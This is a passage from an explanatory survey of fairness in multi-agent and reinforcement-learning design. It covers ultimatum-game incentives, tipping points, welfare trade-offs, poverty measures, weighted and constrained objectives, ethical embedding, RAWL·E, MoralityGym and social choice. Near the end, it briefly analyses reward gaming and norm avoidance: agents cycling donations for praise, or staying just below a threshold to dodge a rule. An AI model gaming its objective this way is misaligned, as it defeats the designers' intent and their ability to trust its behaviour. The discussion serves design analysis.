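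Local monitoring avoids the permanent wage. At 1% exploration, the cheapest scheme for reaching the 99% target pays 0.2 to strict responders who have at most one strict neighbour. Its total cost implies about 60 payments per generation, compared with more than 9,700 under population-wide monitoring. The investor pays only where the behaviour is rare, for instance around an agent that has just switched at random. For the two lower targets, population-wide monitoring is cheaper. How closely the investor should monitor the agents therefore depends on the target, though the table excludes the cost of monitoring.

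No scheme reached 90% at the highest exploration rate, where 20% of agents pick a strategy at random in each generation. At least half of those agents, or 10% of the population, will pick a strategy with a low offer, so fair offers could average 90% only if every other agent were always fair. At 1% exploration, the same calculation gives a maximum of 99.5%, so a target of 99% is close to the limit. Before setting a target, a designer should estimate how much of the bad behaviour comes from error or experiment, because rewards can't remove that part.

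With population-wide monitoring, rewarding only agents who were both fair and strict was always the cheapest option. With local monitoring, the three options had such similar costs at the higher exploration rates that another set of runs might have changed their order. Rewarding all fair proposers was the least reliable option, especially with small payments, because it supports lenient agents, who can't protect themselves against low offers.

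All of these costs apply to populations where half the agents already make fair offers at the start. If nearly all the agents made low offers, an investor would have almost nobody to reward, and the cheap single round of bonuses would probably fail.

### Tipping points

At 0.01% exploration, the same local scheme reaches all three targets for 1,395. A model in *Probabilistic fair behaviors spark its boost in the Ultimatum Game* helps explain this surprising result. Its players can make any offer and tend to copy whoever earns most, but in each round every player has a small probability ρ of acting as a "good Samaritan" who offers 0.5 and rejects anything lower.

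For a very large population, the model reduces to one equation. If f is the share of fair players and nobody acts as a Samaritan, f changes at the rate

f(1 − f)(f − ½).

This is negative below one half, so fairness dies out, and positive above one half, so fairness spreads to everyone. Samaritans lower this tipping point to about 41% when ρ is 3%. When ρ is above 5.3%, the tipping point disappears and the population always becomes fair.

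Simulations with 1,000 players arranged in a line, each with 40 neighbours, agreed well. With ρ above about 5%, every run ended in equal splits. Between 1% and 5%, some runs ended in equal splits and others stayed at low offers. Once a population had become fair, a ρ of about 1% was enough to keep it fair. When anyone could meet anyone and the population started with low offers, ρ had to be more than 10% for the population to become fair.

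In a population like this, behaviour cannot settle at 75%. A push that gets past the tipping point leads to nearly 100%, and a weaker one eventually achieves almost nothing. A designer gains little by asking for 75% instead of 95%, and would do better to find out where the tipping point is and how much support the fair state needs afterwards.

The 5% is a share of actions per round, so applying it is a different test from making 5% of agents permanently fair. It is a stronger push than it sounds, because each player acts as a Samaritan once every 20 rounds on average and may continue to do so if that gives it a higher payoff.

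### When more cooperation lowers welfare

So far, the cost has been treated as a concern only for the investor. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) subtract this cost from the population's total earnings and ask which level of cooperation leaves the highest net total.

In the simulation, 50 players play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Every switch from defecting to cooperating therefore adds 1 to the pair's total. An institution can pay to reward cooperators or to punish defectors.

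In one case, only 0.7 of each unit the institution spends reaches the cooperator. Welfare was highest with a reward of about 1.2, and roughly 50% of players cooperated at that level. That reward costs the institution 1.71, so 0.51 is lost on every cooperator, about half of what cooperating adds. A larger reward would persuade more players to cooperate, but the institution would also lose more on everyone who already cooperated.

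In the other case, the institution punishes defectors, taking 3 units from them for each unit it spends. Welfare peaked with a punishment of about 1.6, at roughly 80% cooperation. At that level, society loses 2.13 for each punished defector, of which the defector loses 1.60 and the institution spends 0.53. Stronger punishment leaves fewer defectors but increases the loss from punishing each one.

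Han and colleagues found a similar conflict when players gave up some of their own payoff to reward or punish one another. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward but less welfare. A designer who compared the two only by how common cooperation became would often choose punishment, leaving the population with lower welfare.

Later work derives such results mathematically. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, study a game in which a cooperator pays c to give another player b. The institution spends θ on each cooperator, and a share a of it arrives. With i cooperators, total welfare is

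i × (b − c − (1 − a)θ).

Each cooperator adds b − c to the total, less the part of the reward that goes to waste. If random changes of strategy are very rare, the reward needed for a long-run cooperation level of ω among N players follows from their model:

θ = [c + b/(N − 1) + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / (β(N − 1))] / a,

where β is again how closely players follow earnings. The logarithm makes high targets expensive. It is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and it has no limit as ω approaches 100%. With 100 players, b = 2, c = 1, a = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the two formulas give:

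| Long-run cooperation | Reward needed per cooperator | Average welfare per player |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.28 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 1.41 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 1.55 | 0.62 |
| 96% | 1.68 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| 99.9% | 2.15 | 0.57 |

Raising cooperation from 90% to 99% takes a larger increase in the reward than raising it from 50% to 90%. Welfare peaks at about 96% cooperation, and players would be worse off at 99.9% than at 90%. For the two incentives that Han and colleagues found best, the same formula gives cooperation of about 69% and 94%, higher than the 50% and 80% they report. Their simulations had somewhat more random change, which explains part of the difference, but the exact position of their peaks is uncertain.

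The main theorem in the 2026 paper is that the reward with the highest welfare is either zero or close to the amount at which cooperators and defectors earn the same, which is 1.28 in the example. The more closely players follow earnings, the closer to that amount a nonzero best reward must be. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that when reward and punishment are equally efficient, reward gives at least as much welfare as punishment of the same strength, provided the efficiency is above a low minimum, which is about 9% for 100 players.

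However, these theorems total welfare only over the period when the population is mixed, which leaves out the time when everybody cooperates. Populations stay mixed longest when cooperators and defectors earn the same, so the measure favours rewards near that point. The long-run averages in the table, which include full cooperation, peak at a reward of 1.68. The mathematics is sound, but an institution that cares about the long run could pay too little if it followed these theorems.

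If rewards are worth more to the players than they cost (a above 1), welfare grows without limit as the reward increases. The best policy is then to hand out as much money as possible, and the level of cooperation hardly matters. This result depends more on the assumed efficiency than on how much cooperation anyone should want.

A target can also lead an institution to spend too little. In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025) placed 10,000 players on a grid and rewarded cooperators who had few cooperative neighbours. Among rewards that produced more than 90% cooperation, the cheapest was about 2.6, but welfare was highest at about 3.0, so an institution seeking the cheapest way to pass 90% would have set the reward too low to maximise welfare. The runs lasted only 50 generations, so the size of the gap may differ over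 longer periods.

### Reasons to want fairness besides total welfare

Han and colleagues conclude that designers should make welfare the main objective. They think this is particularly useful when people disagree about which behaviour to promote, as when a health service is unsure whether vaccination should come first. But they accept that a fair division may be preferable even if the total is lower, as in the ultimatum game.

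In that game, a designer who sets a target for fair offers must justify it by something other than total welfare, because every accepted offer yields the same total. If everyone accepts low offers, money spent on making offers fair adds nothing to the total, and any waste reduces it.

Equality is the obvious reason to want fair offers to be common, but its force depends on who plays which role. In the model of Cimpeanu and colleagues, players propose and respond equally often, so if everyone makes and accepts low offers, nobody ends up worse off than others over a lifetime. The argument from equality is much stronger where roles are fixed, for example if employers always propose wages and workers can only accept or refuse. When roles alternate, the case for fair offers has to rest on how people are treated in each meeting, which is closer to honouring fairness than to promoting it.

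This also affects what a target below 100% means. If each responder can demand fair treatment, the 10% who don't get it under a 90% target have a complaint, however expensive it would be to reach them. The designer stops paying at 90%, but that doesn't make the remaining low offers acceptable. For actions that are merely praiseworthy, a designer can reasonably set the target by comparing costs and benefits.

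### Counting people above a line

A population can meet a target for good conduct while some of its members are always treated badly. On the grid of 10,000 agents, if 90% make fair offers, 1,000 make low ones. If those 1,000 fill a block of 25 by 40, the 874 inside its edge have only low offerers as neighbours, so they never get a fair offer. If the low offerers are spread out evenly, no agent has more than one as a neighbour.

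Designers can avoid this by setting the target for recipients, as the share whose benefit reaches some line. For the four distributions from the running example, three different lines give these shares:

| Distribution | Share with 6 or more | Share with 7 or more | Share with 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 10, 18) | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| B (5, 11, 13) | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| C (7, 8, 12) | 100% | 100% | 33% |
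| D (6, 6, 6) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the line at 6, only C and D would meet a target of 90%. With the line at 10, none of the four would, though A and B would come closest. Raising the line from 6 to 7 would take D from complete success to complete failure, even though nobody has more or less than before.

Economists often reported poverty as the share of people below a poverty line. In *Poverty: An Ordinal Approach to Measurement* (1976), Sen objected that this share does not change when a poor person becomes poorer, and that it can fall when money moves from a very poor person to someone less poor.

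Both problems matter more when an allocator maximises the share than when a statistician reports it. Suppose the line is 10 and the allocator starts from C. It can take 2 from the recipient who has 7 and give it to the one who has 8, which produces (5, 10, 12). This doubles the share that reaches the line from 33% to 67%, but leaves the worst-off recipient with less. Taking the 2 from the richest recipient instead would produce (7, 10, 10), which is clearly better for the worst-off. The share is 67% either way, so maximising it gives the allocator no reason to choose the second transfer over the first.

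The incentive can cause harm even when no one loses anything. If the allocator starting from C receives 2 extra units, only the recipient with 8 can reach the line, so that recipient gets both. In general, raising a headcount takes the fewest resources when the allocator helps those just below the line first and those furthest below it last. An allocator with limited resources may never help those furthest below, even though its reports will show steady progress.

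Counting shortfalls removes part of the incentive. Squaring each shortfall before adding them up removes more, because a large shortfall then counts for much more than a small one. James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed this in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (1984). With the line at 10, the squared shortfalls add up to 64 for A, 25 for B, 13 for C and 48 for D, where lower is better. Taking 2 from the worst-off recipient in C raises its total to 25, while taking 2 from the richest lowers it to 9.

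A designer who needs a simple percentage for the public can keep the headcount and add a floor, for example by requiring that 90% of recipients have at least 10 and nobody has less than 5. The allocator could still favour people close to 10, but it could no longer meet its target while leaving others below 5.

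## Writing a moral preference into an objective function

A designer who has chosen an equity measure, the actions to promote and a target for how common those actions should be still has to combine these with the agent's ordinary task in the objective function. The way they are combined determines what the agent does when the moral preference conflicts with the task.

### A weighted sum

The simplest method multiplies the ethical reward by the ethical weight w and adds the result to the ordinary reward. Suppose an agent can keep a resource for an ordinary reward of 10, or share it for an ordinary reward of 6 and an ethical reward of 1. The total is 10 for keeping and 6 + w for sharing, so the agent shares only if w is greater than 4.

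The weight sets the most ordinary reward the agent will give up for each unit of ethical reward. At w = 5, that limit is 5 units. If keeping earned a reward of 12, the same agent would keep. A weighted sum therefore assumes that moral and ordinary goods can be traded at a fixed rate. Many utilitarians would accept that, but someone who thinks the agent owes others a share would object that a duty shouldn't lapse when breaking it brings a larger reward.

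The method is popular because it makes learning easy. The weighted sum of two long-run totals equals the long-run total of the weighted sums, so the designer can merge the rewards at every step and use any standard learning algorithm. But it also rules out some policies entirely. Here are three policies with their scores at different weights:

| Policy | Ordinary reward | Ethical reward | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2 |
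|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Selfless | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

A designer who wants the balanced policy cannot get it by adjusting the weight w. The balanced policy scores 4 + 4w, which is at most 8 when w is 1 or less, while the selfish policy scores 10. When w is above 1, the selfless policy scores higher than the balanced one, at 10w.

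An agent that flips a coin between the selfish and selfless policies averages 5 on both rewards, which beats the balanced policy's 4 and 4. But as with the lottery over distribution A, a good average does little for someone who meets the agent only once, because that person experiences only one of the two policies.

### Rankings and constraints

A strict ranking compares policies on ethical reward and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. Under this rule, the agent shares even if keeping would earn it an ordinary reward of a million. The rule gives ethics absolute priority, as leximin does for the worst-off, and has the same drawback. An agent that can always do a little more good will never do its task. Of the three policies, ranking ethical reward first selects the selfless one, and ranking ordinary reward first selects the selfish one.

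Some researchers relax the ranking with slack, which lets the agent fall short of the best ethical reward by a set amount. If the best ethical reward is 10 and the slack is 6, any policy with an ethical reward of at least 4 is acceptable. The agent then picks the balanced policy because it has the highest ordinary reward among the acceptable ones.

A constraint sets the limit directly. The agent maximises ordinary reward among policies that earn at least 4 units of ethical reward, or that commit no more than a certain number of violations. This is the closest of these methods to a theory of rights, since no ordinary gain can justify crossing the limit. But good conduct beyond the limit earns no extra reward, so a constraint suits required actions better than merely praiseworthy ones.

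Constraints in reinforcement learning are often weaker than they sound because they usually limit the expected total of violations. A limit of 0.1 deaths per run permits, on average, one death in every ten runs. An agent allowed to randomise could also meet the requirement of 4 units by acting selfishly 60% of the time and selflessly 40% of the time.

Sometimes no available action satisfies every constraint. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) discusses Jiminy, a system that handles such dilemmas by weighing the arguments of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. People can inspect its reasoning, but systems of this kind struggle in large environments where the effects of actions are uncertain. Learning agents cope better with these conditions, but it is harder to tell what they have learned. Alcaraz combines the two approaches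 by using advisers with explicit reasoning to supervise a learning agent.

### Ethical embedding

If an environment is finite, the temptation to behave badly has an upper limit, so a large enough weight produces the same behaviour as a strict ranking. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, show how to calculate such a weight for a population of agents. They call the procedure ethical embedding. Each agent learns from the reward

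R₀ + w(R_N + R_E),

where R₀ is its ordinary reward. R_N is zero or negative and punishes violations of moral requirements, while R_E is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy actions. All agents get the same ethical rewards for the same actions, and no single action can earn both a punishment and a reward.

A policy counts as ethical only if it does as well as possible on R_N and on R_E separately. By this definition, good deeds can't make up for a violation. The target for each agent is the ethical policy that earns it the most ordinary reward. The calculation has three steps:

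1. Hold the other agents' behaviour fixed in any way at all, and find each agent's best policy under a strict ranking with ethical reward on top. These policies together are the target.
2. Hold the other agents to their target policies, and find the smallest w at which each agent's own target policy also maximises its weighted reward.
3. Give everyone the largest of these weights.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weight because an excessive one could make the ordinary reward negligible and disrupt learning. They use the same weight for every agent because it seemed unfair to reward some more than others for behaving well.

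The main theorem assumes that each agent has a policy that is ethically best whatever the others do, and that also earns it the most among ethical policies. Under that assumption, some weight w on ethical reward makes this policy the agent's best choice whatever the others do. Each unethical policy earns less ethical reward than this one in some situation, so it stops being attractive once w passes a threshold. The proof relies on the number of deterministic policies being finite, so that the highest of these thresholds is enough for all of them.

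This shows that a sufficient weight exists, but the three steps find it only if an agent needs the strongest incentive when everybody else is already behaving well. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind problems where a few agents can do all the good required, as when one passer-by can rescue a drowning child. The guarantee follows almost immediately from this condition, so the difficult part is checking that the condition holds. They leave to future work a general test for whether an environment has the required policies.

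### Learning to donate

The test case is a game in which two agents gather apples on a grid of 12 cells. Three cells regrow apples, each with a 5% chance per step when empty and unoccupied. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive, and when both reach for the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. The designers added a donation box. An agent with more than 10 apples earns 0.7 units of ethical reward for donating one, and an agent that takes from the box when it already has 10 loses 1 unit.

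A donation also costs the giver 1 unit of ordinary reward, so w must be above 1.43 for the donation to pay immediately. With room for five apples in the box, the calculation gave a weight of 1.6 for the efficient agent and 2.6 for the other, so both received 2.6. After training, the agents played 50 test games of 400 steps with each size of box. The Gini index here is scaled so that it reaches 1 when one of the two agents has everything:

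| Environment | Apples, less efficient agent | Apples, efficient agent | Apples left in the box | Games where both survived | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box for 1 apple | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The efficient agent learned to secure its own survival and then donate. The other agent learned to take from the box until it had enough, and later it donated too. Nobody told either agent which role to play, and survival improved greatly.

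The fall in the Gini index is less impressive because both agents end up with fewer apples with the largest box than with the smallest, and more than a third of all the apples sit unused. This levelling down happens because the agents earn the ethical reward for donating whether or not anyone needs the donation. Once both agents have enough to survive, further donations only fill the box.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also tested agents that strictly rank ethics and ordinary reward themselves. When ethics came first, both agents survived, but the efficient one finished with about five fewer apples than under the weighted sum. When ordinary reward came first, neither used the box and the less efficient agent died. The researchers conclude that a designer who can't control how other people's agents rank their objectives should change the rewards in the environment instead. That works only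 if those agents pursue the reward on offer, so in practice the designer may have to pay for good behaviour, as the outside investor does in the ultimatum game.

### From one value to a value system

The apple game promotes a single value, beneficence, but most people hold several values and care about some more than others. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Rodriguez-Soto's group on a learning agent with a value system, meaning a set of values in strict order. The agent follows these values and respects given norms while pursuing its own goals, and the designers express all of this through rewards.

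Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead give each value its own reward and define an agent's value system as the weights it gives those rewards. One of their examples is choosing a route through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Suppose two drivers both care more about safety than speed. A driver who ranks the two values refuses a slightly riskier road however much time it saves, while one who weights them takes it if it saves enough time.

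Weights can express differences of degree that a ranking can't, and they make it possible to infer people's values from their choices. But like any weighted sum, they can't represent some sensible preferences. If the three policies above were routes, with speed and safety in place of the two rewards, no set of weights could describe a driver who always takes the balanced route, and a program that assumes weights would have to treat that preference as an error.

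### A signal the agent gives itself

Agents can also generate the ethical part of their reward themselves. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* introduces RAWL·E, a method that gives each agent a module based on maximin. The module compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after the agent acts. The agent adds 0.4 to its reward if the lowest well-being has risen and subtracts 0.4 if it has fallen. The paper compares these signals to happiness at helping and to guilt. Its account of the experiments describes a stricter penalty, for agents that could have helped the worst-off but did something else.

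The signal is cruder than maximin because its size is fixed. In the running example, moving directly from A to C raises the lowest benefit from 2 to 7 and earns 0.4, while going from A to C through B earns 0.8. The signal also doesn't give the worst-off absolute priority, because the agent adds it to its other rewards.

The experiments put four agents on a grid where they could pick berries, eat them or throw them to one another. In one scenario, tall agents could see only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent had its own allotment, and some allotments yielded more than others. The comparison group consisted of ordinary learning agents. Each kind of society played 2,000 games of up to 50 steps, with these average results:

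| Measure | Height scenario: ordinary | Height scenario: RAWL·E | Allotments: ordinary | Allotments: RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.8 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Total well-being | 35.3 | 37.1 | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| Berries eaten by the agent with fewest | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Length of the game in steps | 38.1 | 40.5 | 47.4 | 48.2 |

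RAWL·E societies were clearly more equal than ordinary societies, and their worst-off members had higher well-being. They also made more use of cooperative norms, such as throwing a berry when in good health. They lasted one to two steps longer, a statistically significant but negligible difference. The agents who ate least did not eat significantly more than those in ordinary societies. Well-being includes the berries an agent is carrying, so much of the worst-off members' improvement may have come from uneaten berries.

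It is also hard to tell how much of the effect comes from maximin. Throwing a berry earned 0.5 in both societies, but eating one earned 1.0 for ordinary agents and only 0.8 for RAWL·E agents, because the designers wanted to avoid giving RAWL·E agents more reward overall. A throw that helps the worst-off earns a RAWL·E agent an immediate reward of 0.9, which is more than the 0.8 for eating but less than the 1.0 that eating would have earned without the cut. A fairer test would include ordinary agents that also earn 0.8 for eating.

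In the published settings, each agent starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 per step, so no agent could starve within 50 steps, yet many games ended early. Some of the stated numbers are probably wrong, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

### Several moral theories at once

RAWL·E's designers recommend combining several principles, because any single one can give strange results or fail to favour one action over another. Adding up fixed-size signals is a poor way to combine them, because it ignores how large each change is. For example, if an agent receives 0.4 when the lowest benefit rises and loses 0.4 when the total falls, an action that raises the lowest benefit by 3 and lowers the total by only 1 gives the agent a net signal of zero.

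Philosophers who study moral uncertainty suggest giving each theory a probability of being right. An agent can then choose the action with the highest expected moral value, much as it would under uncertainty about the weather. Suppose a designer is 60% confident in the utilitarian sum and 40% confident in maximin. The four distributions then score as follows:

| Method | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
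| Follow the likelier theory | 30 | 29 | 27 | 18 | A |
| Average the raw scores | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.0 | 13.2 | B |
| Rescale each theory from 0 to 1, then average | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.32 | C |

The probabilities are the same in every row, so the choice depends entirely on how the designer compares the theories. A designer who follows the more probable theory ignores maximin. One who averages raw scores assumes that one unit of total benefit matters as much as one unit for the worst-off, a comparison that isn't part of either theory.

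Rescaling makes the choice depend on options that nobody wants, even though it seems to treat the theories equally. Removing D narrows the range of utilitarian scores from 18–30 to 27–30. The small differences between A, B and C then count for much more, and the choice changes from C to B.

Ecoffet and Lehman applied these ideas to learning agents in *Reinforcement Learning under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Partly because moral theories have no common unit, they proposed voting schemes in which each theory's influence depends on the designer's confidence in it. Voting avoids comparing the theories' scores directly, but the voting rules still determine how much extra influence a theory can have on a choice to which it assigns high stakes.

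All these methods assume that moral disagreement resembles uncertainty about facts, and that a compromise between theories therefore makes sense. Someone who believes that a right is absolute won't accept giving it a weight of 40%. The methods suit a designer who is unsure which theory is right better than a group whose members are each certain of a different one.

### How well agents follow ranked norms

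*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents respect an order of priorities. It contains 98 dilemmas based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. The agent is a robot that has to reach a goal on a grid. It can pull levers to divert trolleys or push people onto the tracks.

In one dilemma, five people die if the robot does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes that person in front of the trolley. The designer ranks two norms, one against causing harm by a personal act such as a push and one against deaths. The benchmark then turns the ranking into a weighted sum, with weights steep enough that a 1% improvement on the higher norm outweighs everything below it. With two norms the weights are 200 and 1, and a third norm on top would get 20,200. The scores for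 this dilemma follow from those weights:

| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks higher | Score if avoiding deaths ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The best action changes with the ranking, as it should, but the scores are easy to misread. If avoiding personal harm ranks higher, letting two more people die lowers the robot's score by 0.002. If avoiding deaths ranks higher, even the best action scores only 0.796, so a score well below 1 may still be the best possible. Anyone using the benchmark should look at the score for each norm as well as the total.

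Rosen and colleagues compared several ways of training agents in 14 combinations of norms and dilemmas:

| Training | Lowest score | Highest score | Combinations where random moves scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.02 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Task reward minus weighted moral cost | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Constraint, with a penalty that adjusts during training (PPO-Lagrangian) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 13 |
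| Constraint, with cautious policy updates (CPO) | 0.47 | 0.91 | 2 |

The weighted sum did best in every combination, although constraints seem a more natural way to express a prohibition. One of the two constraint methods did worse than moving at random almost everywhere. Random robots did well in some dilemmas, scoring up to 0.96, perhaps because they rarely pushed anyone.

These results do not support weighted sums in general, because experts had tuned the reward in the winning method, and its moral cost used the same steep weights as the final score. The comparison does show that a constraint written into the objective may have little effect on what an agent learns. It is only indirectly relevant to allocators, since none of the dilemmas involves dividing a resource. Allocators also face choices between norms of equal importance, which the benchmark excludes because it requires norms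 to be strictly ranked.

### What most designers do

The systematic review by Vishwanath and colleagues shows which of these methods researchers used in papers published before January 2024. It lists 22 papers that put the ethics in the reward function and eight that change the agent's policy, often by having the agent learn from demonstrations. Thirteen papers treat ethics as one of several objectives, while only three appear under constrained or safe learning. The review gives its number of papers as both 62 and 48, so the size of the sample is unclear.

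The review's counts of moral theories need some care, because its labels describe where the rewards came from better than how the agent treats them. The reviewers classed a paper as rule-based if it encoded norms, even when the agent then maximised a total, and as consequentialist if it had no explicit rules. By that standard, ethical embedding and a fine for speeding would both count as rule-based, though both work by giving violations a penalty that the agent weighs against other rewards.

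The review also found that researchers usually compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics at all. The main comparisons in the apple and berry experiments do the same. They show that a moral reward has an effect, but not whether maximin works better than the Nash product, or a weighted sum better than a constraint. Vishwanath and colleagues warn of "anecdotal ethics", in which developers base methods on their own moral intuitions, and call for closer ties with moral philosophy and psychology.

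### What a proof of alignment covers

Ethical embedding comes with a proof, which few other methods offer, but the proof guarantees only that agents will follow the values someone has written in. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that if a malicious designer supplied the wrong ethical rewards, the agents would maximise them just as reliably. They recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real application.

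A defender can reply that no mathematical result could show that beneficence is a good value, but that the proof still helps a designer find out why agents behave badly. The values may be wrong or the weight too small, and the proof lets the designer rule out the weight and concentrate on the values. Others can also read and criticise those values because they are written into the reward function.

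This is a good reply as long as the proof's conditions hold, but whether they do also depends on the reward values. In the apple game, an agent with plenty of apples loses 1 unit of ethical reward by taking one from the box and gains 0.7 by putting it back, so it has no reason to make a round trip that loses 0.3. If donating earned 2.34 instead, each round trip would gain 1.34 under the game's rules, and an agent with a large ethical weight would do best by moving apples in and out of the box forever. This contradicts the statement by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that any other positive reward for donating, such as 2.34, would lead to the same behaviour.

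The theorem is not at fault, but it assumes that one policy is best both at avoiding violations and at collecting praise. This game appears to have no such policy, because an agent that repeatedly takes apples and returns them collects more praise than one that leaves the box alone, even at 0.7 per donation. The agents behaved well because the praise per donation, 0.7, happens to be less than 1.

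Alcaraz studies a related problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent games a norm instead of complying with it. For example, a rule against taking donations while wealthy could lead an agent to stay just below the threshold for wealth. The apple game discourages this by penalizing agents for every step they spend with fewer than 10 apples, but designers can close only the loopholes they think of. They therefore need to test what agents do under the finished formula, including in situations they consider unlikely, even when they have a proof and are confident in their values.

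## Whose values should count

A proof that agents will follow their objective does not settle whose values the objective should contain. Philosophers and AI researchers give five main answers: the best moral theory the designer can find, the preferences of the public, the wishes of the people affected, the result of a fair procedure, or a mixture of rival moral theories.

Suppose a health agency has to choose one distribution from the running example as its allocator's goal. A gives the three recipients 2, 10 and 18; B gives them 5, 11 and 13; C gives them 7, 8 and 12; and D gives them 6 each. The agency can rule out D because everyone does better under C.

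### The designer's moral theory

Those who want the designer to apply a moral theory argue that popularity doesn't make a moral claim true, and that people who study moral arguments can judge better than a crowd which theory has the strongest arguments. They conclude that the agency should find that theory and have its allocator follow it. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives two examples of such "predetermined ethical views": maximising the welfare of all sentient beings, and maximising the fitness of ecosystems.

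The premise about expertise is the weak one. People who have studied the arguments for decades still disagree, and here a utilitarian would choose A while someone who applies maximin would choose C. Whichever theory the agency picks, it can't prove to those who lose by the choice that it picked correctly. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, quote the developers of Delphi, a program that learned from people's moral judgements. They thought that imposing their own values was "not an appropriate social role for scientists alone". (This Baum is Kevin, not Seth.)

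A defender can reply that disagreement doesn't make all moral theories equally good, and that they agree on many things, such as that C is better than D. A designer who publishes a theory with its arguments also gives critics specific claims to criticise. These points are enough to justify ruling out D. But to choose among A, B and C, the agency needs a reason why one expert's view should prevail over another's, and the theory it favours cannot provide one.

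### The public's preferences

The case for following the public's values rests on two premises. The first, held by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Seth Baum quotes, is that the people who program an AI have no prior claim to a bigger vote than anyone else. The second is that designers can collect and combine people's preferences without letting their own moral views determine the result. If both are true, the allocator should follow the combined preferences.

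Some supporters of voting argue that crowds judge better than individuals. They rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns yes-or-no questions with a correct answer. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time in a group of nine and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority in a group of nine is right 27% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that voters are rarely independent and that a panel of experts could use the same theorem. Applying the theorem to moral questions also assumes that there is a moral truth, which many people who favour voting doubt.

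Seth Baum argues that designers cannot stay neutral. A designer who wants an AI to follow the public's views must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Even a vote on who may vote requires someone to have already chosen the voters. Women in the United States, for example, gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

### People nobody can ask

The most familiar problem of standing is whether children should have it. About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Baum thinks leaving children out may change little if their parents have standing, but that it is arguably unfair and could bias the results on issues where young people think differently.

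Future people are at a disadvantage because most people care less about future gains and losses than about present ones. If only living people's values count, an allocator could use up a reservoir with the approval of everyone it has to consider. But the living could have little influence if every future person also had a vote, because future generations could vastly outnumber them.

People who don't exist yet can't answer surveys, so a proxy must speak for them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues for combining people's views using methods from voting theory, and suggests proxies for small children and animals as well. The designer must then decide who appoints the proxies, how they should work out what those they represent want, and how many votes they get.

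### Measuring what people value

The values an AI system attributes to a person often depend on how it learns them. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that follows her stated view of how she ought to drive will save energy. Designers could try to work out what she would want after careful reflection, but they would have to decide how long she reflects and whether alone or in discussion with others.

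People's values can differ greatly. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that found people discount future gains and losses at annual rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit ten years away counts nearly twice as much as the same benefit today, while at an infinite rate it counts for nothing.

Simple comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one option gives everyone a benefit of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average is the same, but the Nash product, which multiplies people's benefits together, favours the first option. If each person makes only one comparison, the designer can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two options from one split between strong opposing preferences, and may therefore rule out egalitarian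 objectives without intending to. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart.

### Nine stakeholders and three winners

Suppose the agency asks nine stakeholders to rank the distributions, and each follows one of the equity measures from earlier:

| Stakeholders | Measure they follow | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Utilitarian sum | A | B | C |
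| 3 | Maximin | C | B | A |
| 2 | Nash product | B | C | A |

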